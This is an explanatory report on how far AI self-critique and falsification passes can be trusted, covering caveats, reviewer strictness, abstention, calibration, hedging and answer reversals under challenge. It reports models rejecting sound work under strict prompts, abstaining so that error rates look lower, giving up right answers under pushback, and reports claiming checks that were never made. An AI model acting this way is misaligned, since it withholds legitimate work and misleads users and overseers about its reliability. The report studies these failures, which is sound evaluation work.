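Caveats can make a report sound careful whether or not they help. Like a rejection, the caveat "this may be wrong" is informative only if the assistant adds it to wrong answers more often than to right ones. Suppose an assistant gets 70 of 100 questions right, and adds the caveat to 18 of its 30 wrong answers and 14 of its 70 right ones. An answer with the caveat has a 56% chance of being wrong, and an answer without it has an 18% chance. If the assistant instead adds the caveat to half of each group, the chance is 30% with or without it.

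### Separating better judgement from a stricter threshold

An objection multiplies the odds that an answer is wrong by c/f, the catch rate divided by the false rejection rate, so judging its value requires both rates. In *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), for example, a recheck request framed as coming from an authority led a model to find both errors it had missed. But the model also raised speculative concerns about a case with a verified correct answer, although it kept the right number. Testing only flawed cases would have missed those concerns and made the recheck look completely successful.

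Psychologists separate the two effects with signal detection theory. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the usual formulas, which in terms of the two rates are

sensitivity = z(c) − z(f)

threshold = −½ (z(c) + z(f))

where z converts a percentage into standard deviations on a bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. Sensitivity measures how well a reviewer tells wrong answers from right ones. The threshold measures how much evidence of a fault the reviewer needs before objecting. A reviewer that becomes stricter without becoming more perceptive has a lower threshold and the same sensitivity.

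*SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared a standard prompt with an "aggressive" one that differed in little except strictness. Twelve models read 1,099 research plans taken from submissions to a machine-learning conference, with the results removed, and judged whether the planned experiments could properly test the hypothesis. Peer reviewers' scores determined which plans counted as unsound (458) and which as sound (641). The standard prompt asked for a structured assessment, while the aggressive prompt told models to call a plan unsound unless it was clearly strong and well justified.

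The first two columns below give the catch rate and the false rejection rate. The last two are calculated from them and show how much an objection multiplies the odds that a plan is unsound.

| Model | Standard prompt | Aggressive prompt | Factor, standard | Factor, aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 28.2%, 2.8% | 72.2%, 33.6% | 10 | 2.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37.2%, 5.2% | 94.4%, 81.2% | 7.2 | 1.2 |
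| GPT-5.4 | 64.6%, 25.4% | 100%, 100% | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| Kimi-Linear-48B | 13.8%, 15.4% | 50.3%, 53.0% | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Average of all 12 | 26.0%, 8.2% | 80.1%, 63.8% | 3.2 | 1.3 |

The average catch rate tripled, but that figure is misleading on its own. GPT-5.4 now rejected every plan, and Kimi objected to more than three times as many plans as before while still telling sound from unsound no better than chance. Sensitivity, calculated from each model's rates, fell clearly in seven models, including Opus (from 1.33 to 1.01), and barely changed in three. The formula doesn't work for GPT-5.4 and its smaller version because they rejected nearly every plan.

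Approval was stronger evidence that a plan was sound under the aggressive prompt. Based on the average rates, it multiplied the odds that a plan was sound by 1.8, compared with 1.2 under the standard prompt. A laboratory with far more plans than it can run might therefore prefer the aggressive prompt. Someone reading objections to a single plan would be worse off with it, because the objections would appear almost regardless of the plan's quality.

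The peer reviewers had seen the finished papers, so their scores may reflect results that the models were not given. Twelve researchers therefore judged 327 of the plans without seeing results, and under the standard prompt the models still approved 64.8% of the plans that these researchers considered unsound. The aggressive prompt shows the effect of harshness alone, not of a full falsification pass, because it didn't require the models to list suspicions or run tests.

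### When "uncertain" hides the failure

A system that is allowed to abstain can also report fewer errors by abstaining more often. For example, four systems might each decide which of 100 scientific claims to accept, when 25 of the claims are true.

| What the system does | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | False discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 25 | 75 | 75% |
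| Returns "uncertain" on four in five, at random | 5 | 15 | 75% |
| Returns "uncertain" on everything | 0 | 0 | undefined |
| Tells most true claims from false ones | 20 | 5 | 20% |

The system in the second row reports 60 fewer false claims than the one in the first, but its judgement is no better and its claims are no more trustworthy. The system in the third row reports no claims, so its false discovery rate is zero divided by zero. An average that leaves out such cases would hide the system's failure to find anything.

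*Propose, Critique, Falsify*, a benchmark presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, tested whether pipelines of several agents could lower the false discovery rate of AI-generated scientific claims. It covered biomedical claims, synthetic statistical experiments and judgements of whether an idea was new. Across five models, the pipelines greatly increased the number of true claims that the system failed to accept, mostly because models returned "uncertain". The paper calls this "conservatism-as-abstention".

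Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o became too conservative, and their false discovery rate was undefined in many conditions. GPT-5.4 accepted nearly all claims and had a false discovery rate of 0.75. A model that accepts everything has a rate equal to the share of false claims in the test, as in the first row of the table, so GPT-5.4's rate probably reflects the mix of claims more than any checking.

Repeated self-refinement raised the false discovery rate in every model tested, possibly because rewriting a claim to answer criticism makes it harder to object to but doesn't make it true.

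GPT-5.4 was lenient here, but in Ho and colleagues' experiment a single instruction made it reject everything. Bias therefore depends on the task and the prompt as well as the model, so developers have to test a pass in the form people will use. *Propose, Critique, Falsify* concludes that pipeline design alone can't remove such biases. That may be true when models only discuss a claim, but it is less convincing for passes with external checks, since BlackSwan improved all five models Oh and colleagues tried it with.

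Newer models have replaced all three models named here. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026), for example, tests Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-6 Astra. The older models erred in different directions, so their results are a poor guide to which way the newer ones err.

Abstention is useful when the withheld answers would mostly have been wrong. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Abdaljalil and Serpedin (2026) had models verify scientific claims and abstain when their confidence was low. Accuracy differed little between models, but abstaining substantially reduced the error rate among the claims the models judged, and they still judged a moderate share.

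One fair way to compare two systems is to have both answer the same share of questions and compare their accuracy. Another is to set the same maximum error rate for both and compare how much each finds. Kostka and Chudziak took the second approach in *Controlling Uncertainty and Hallucination Risk in Multi-Agent Fact Verification*. With the false discovery rate limited to 2%, simple methods recovered 47.4% of the true claims, while a method that lowers confidence when agents disagree about the facts recovered 71.7%.

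### Whether criticism improves stated confidence

Instead of accepting or rejecting an answer, a model can state a probability that it is right. The usual measure of such statements is expected calibration error. Researchers sort n answers into groups by stated confidence, compare each group's accuracy with its average confidence, and take the weighted average of the gaps:

calibration error = Σ (n_g / n) × |accuracy_g − confidence_g|

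where n_g is the number of answers in group g. A model that is right 60% of the time and always says "90% sure" has an error of 0.30. If it always says "60% sure", the error is zero, but a reader still can't tell which answers to doubt. That takes discrimination, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is guessing. Models tend to be overconfident, so criticism that makes them less sure of everything improves calibration without improving discrimination.

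*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) reports both measures and comes closest to isolating a falsification pass. Agents estimated the chance that finished programming work would succeed. Some simply reviewed the work, while others first had to "actively search for bugs and failure modes".

| Reviewer | Calibration error, ordinary | Calibration error, bug search | Discrimination, ordinary | Discrimination, bug search |
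|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 0.42 | 0.30 | about 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Claude | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| Gemini | – | – | 0.51 | 0.57 |

For GPT, looking for bugs seems to have added only caution. It lowered the calibration error by 28% but left the model about as bad as before at telling successes from failures. Claude and Gemini got better at this, though a score of 0.64 is still far from reliable. The bug search also took 23.4 steps per task instead of 12.7 and cost $0.52 instead of $0.23, so some of the benefit may come from the extra reading rather than the instruction to look for faults.

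In an earlier experiment, reported in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave a new instance of a reasoning model the original reasoning and answer, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. The new instance could not change the answer. A neutral request to reconsider sometimes raised confidence. A request to find flaws lowered the calibration error of o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, especially on difficult factual questions, but made Claude 3.7 Sonnet more overconfident. The experiment measured calibration, not discrimination, so it doesn't show whether confidence fell more for wrong answers than for right ones.

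Repeating the criticism doesn't reliably help either. In *CritiCal*, Zong, Liu and colleagues (2025) had four models reassess their answers and their confidence up to five times. Accuracy did not improve notably, and calibration improved slightly in mathematics but worsened on factual questions. With the same questions and instructions, Llama's stated confidence fell under repeated criticism while Qwen's rose. A drop from "90% sure" to "70% sure" after a review may therefore depend more on the model than on whether the answer is right.

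### What hedging words convey

Most reports express uncertainty with phrases such as "I think" or "it is likely that" instead of percentages. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested whether 13 models use such phrases consistently, even if not in the way people do. They sampled several more answers to each question and rated the model's confidence in a sentence higher when fewer of the new answers contradicted it. For each phrase, they averaged this confidence over all the sentences in which the model used it.

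Within a single task, the averages for different phrases were close together, with a standard deviation of 8% to 29% of their mean, depending on the model. The meaning of a phrase also shifted between tasks. For GPT-5, the confidence attached to a phrase on one task was off by an average of 0.11 (on a scale from 0 to 1) on new questions of the same kind and by 0.26 on questions of another kind.

Models ranked their phrases in a fairly stable order, but much of that stability came from sentences with no hedge. When Liu and Cohan left those out, the correlation between Qwen3-32B's rankings on different tasks fell from 0.88 to 0.27. A reader can perhaps learn something from whether a model hedges, but little from its choice between "probably" and "possibly".

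This measure tracks how consistent a model is, and a model can be consistently wrong. *Pinocchio* (2026) addresses accuracy more directly, using a system trained to predict from a question and a model's response whether the response is wrong. Removing every hedge word from the responses changed the system's discrimination by only 0.0015, and adding hedges lowered it by 0.0185. The system evidently detected signs of error with little help from the hedges. Neither experiment included hedges written after a falsification pass, so we don't know whether a pass would make them more informative.

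### Giving up right answers when challenged

The simplest challenge is "Are you sure?" According to *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), models in a 2023 experiment reversed 46% of their answers when asked this, averaged over ten models and seven tasks. Saadat and Nemzer (2026), in *Certainty robustness*, tried the question on newer models with 200 reasoning and mathematics questions. In a separate run that started from the same first answers, they instead told the models "You are wrong!"

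| Model | "Are you sure?": right answers lost | "Are you sure?": wrong answers corrected | "You are wrong!": right answers lost | "You are wrong!": wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2 of 169 | 7 of 31 | 14 of 169 | 11 of 31 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 of 131 | 10 of 69 | 93 of 131 | 11 of 69 |
| GPT-5.2 | 72 of 133 | 6 of 67 | 30 of 133 | 11 of 67 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 6 of 73 | 12 of 127 | 14 of 73 | 18 of 127 |

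After a polite question, GPT-5.2 gave up more than half of its right answers and corrected 9% of its wrong ones. Sonnet's answers hardly changed after the question, but it gave up 71% of its right answers when contradicted. Only Gemini, in both runs, corrected a clearly larger share of its wrong answers than it gave up of its right ones. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports that two smaller models, a Qwen and a Llama, gave up 42% and 43% of their right answers under pushback and corrected only 12.5% and 14% of their wrong ones.

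Some answers would change even without a challenge, because models vary from one attempt to the next. Huang and Zhang therefore replayed each conversation with and without the user's challenge and counted only the difference. They tested eleven models, mostly with thinking turned off, in about 760,000 replays. The models that gave in most to a user who stated the opposite opinion differed from those that gave in most to a user who only expressed doubt.

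In one set of problems, the models had to follow two counters through a short program, so each reversal was clearly right or wrong. Without a challenge, Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed its calculations in 15% of its second replies. Under four of the six polite challenges, this rose to between 70% and 91%, and most of the replies with calculations ended with the right answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually gave way without recalculating. When a fairly confident user disagreed, it abandoned right answers more readily than wrong ones. Someone who only counted reversals would see the same weakness in both models, although Sonnet was correcting itself.

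None of these experiments isolates a falsification pass. "Are you sure?" doesn't name a possible fault, so the only new information is that the user seems doubtful. A critic's objection is more specific, but a false objection may also be more persuasive. *Who Flips?* (2026) tested this by having models write arguments for wrong answers and then challenging right answers with them. Models changed their answers more often on moral disputes, security studies and law than on mathematics, where an argument is easier to check.

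Models can also give an objection too much weight. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, asked Gemma 3 12B about the latitudes of cities, then told it what another model had supposedly answered and how accurate that model was. Suppose Gemma is 80% sure of one of two options, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time picks the other. By Bayes' rule, its confidence should fall to

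(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 63%

and it should keep its answer. When Gemma couldn't see its earlier answer, its confidence fell on average 2.6 times as far as it should have. In this example, that would take it to about 37%, and it would switch. Agreement moved it by almost exactly the right amount. When Gemma could see its earlier answer, it changed its mind much less often, but partly because seeing the answer made it more confident without any new evidence. Hiding the answer therefore removes one bias and leaves the model more exposed to a bad objection.

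### What to report after a pass

If neither a report's tone nor a changed answer shows that a pass worked, the report has to describe what the pass did. For the dinner bill, a useful record might look like this.

| Objection tried | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody on the invitation didn't come | A message sent that afternoon, in which one guest cancels | Confirmed |
| Somebody has already paid | No transfer in the payment history since the dinner | Dismissed for transfers; cash wouldn't appear |
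| Somebody came who wasn't invited | Nothing in the messages either way | Unresolved; the host would know |

Below it, the agent would state that the answer had changed, from eight shares of one eighth to seven shares of one seventh.

Listing the objections lets the reader notice a missing one, such as that a guest drank nothing and had agreed to pay less. Including the evidence lets the reader check a verdict without repeating the whole search, and it exposes weak tests. If the agent searched only for "cancel", for example, the reader can see that it could have missed a message reading "can't make it". VulnHunter's requirement to cite a file and line for a dismissal serves the same purpose.

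Unresolved objections need their own entries, because the user can't work out what to ask the host from a general warning that "some details may be inaccurate". The user also needs to know whether the answer changed, because a revised answer is a new candidate that the pass may not have tested. Checking it later in the same conversation may be too lenient. *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* (2026) describes how an earlier, completed repair makes a model less likely to object, which is a reason to check the revised answer in a fresh session.

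The statement "I considered alternatives" contains none of this information. A model can write it after searching the inbox, after thinking of one weak objection, or after doing nothing. If the alternatives were irrelevant, the statement can be true whether the answer is good or bad.

When Huang and Zhang replaced a model's earlier reply to a moral question with text that claimed careful deliberation but gave no argument, the model became less likely to abandon its verdict under pressure. The claim had much of the effect of a real argument, though that effect was small. Similarly, Sonnet 4.6 was less likely to give up a wrong answer when challenged if it had seen a planted calculation containing the error than if it had seen only the wrong value, although it still corrected many of these answers.

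*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) argues that listing more asserted steps makes model reviewers reject more correct work, because the reviewers can't tell which option a step refers to and see no evidence for it. It recommends labelling each excerpt with the option it describes. So a record with three specific objections and their evidence is likely to be more useful than one with twenty lines of "verified".

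Even a detailed record covers only one answer, and the evidence in it may be selective or misread. A developer can test how far to trust such records by running the same pass on answers already known to be right or wrong. The developer can then publish how often the pass raised objections to right answers and to wrong ones, how often it abstained, and how many right answers it changed.
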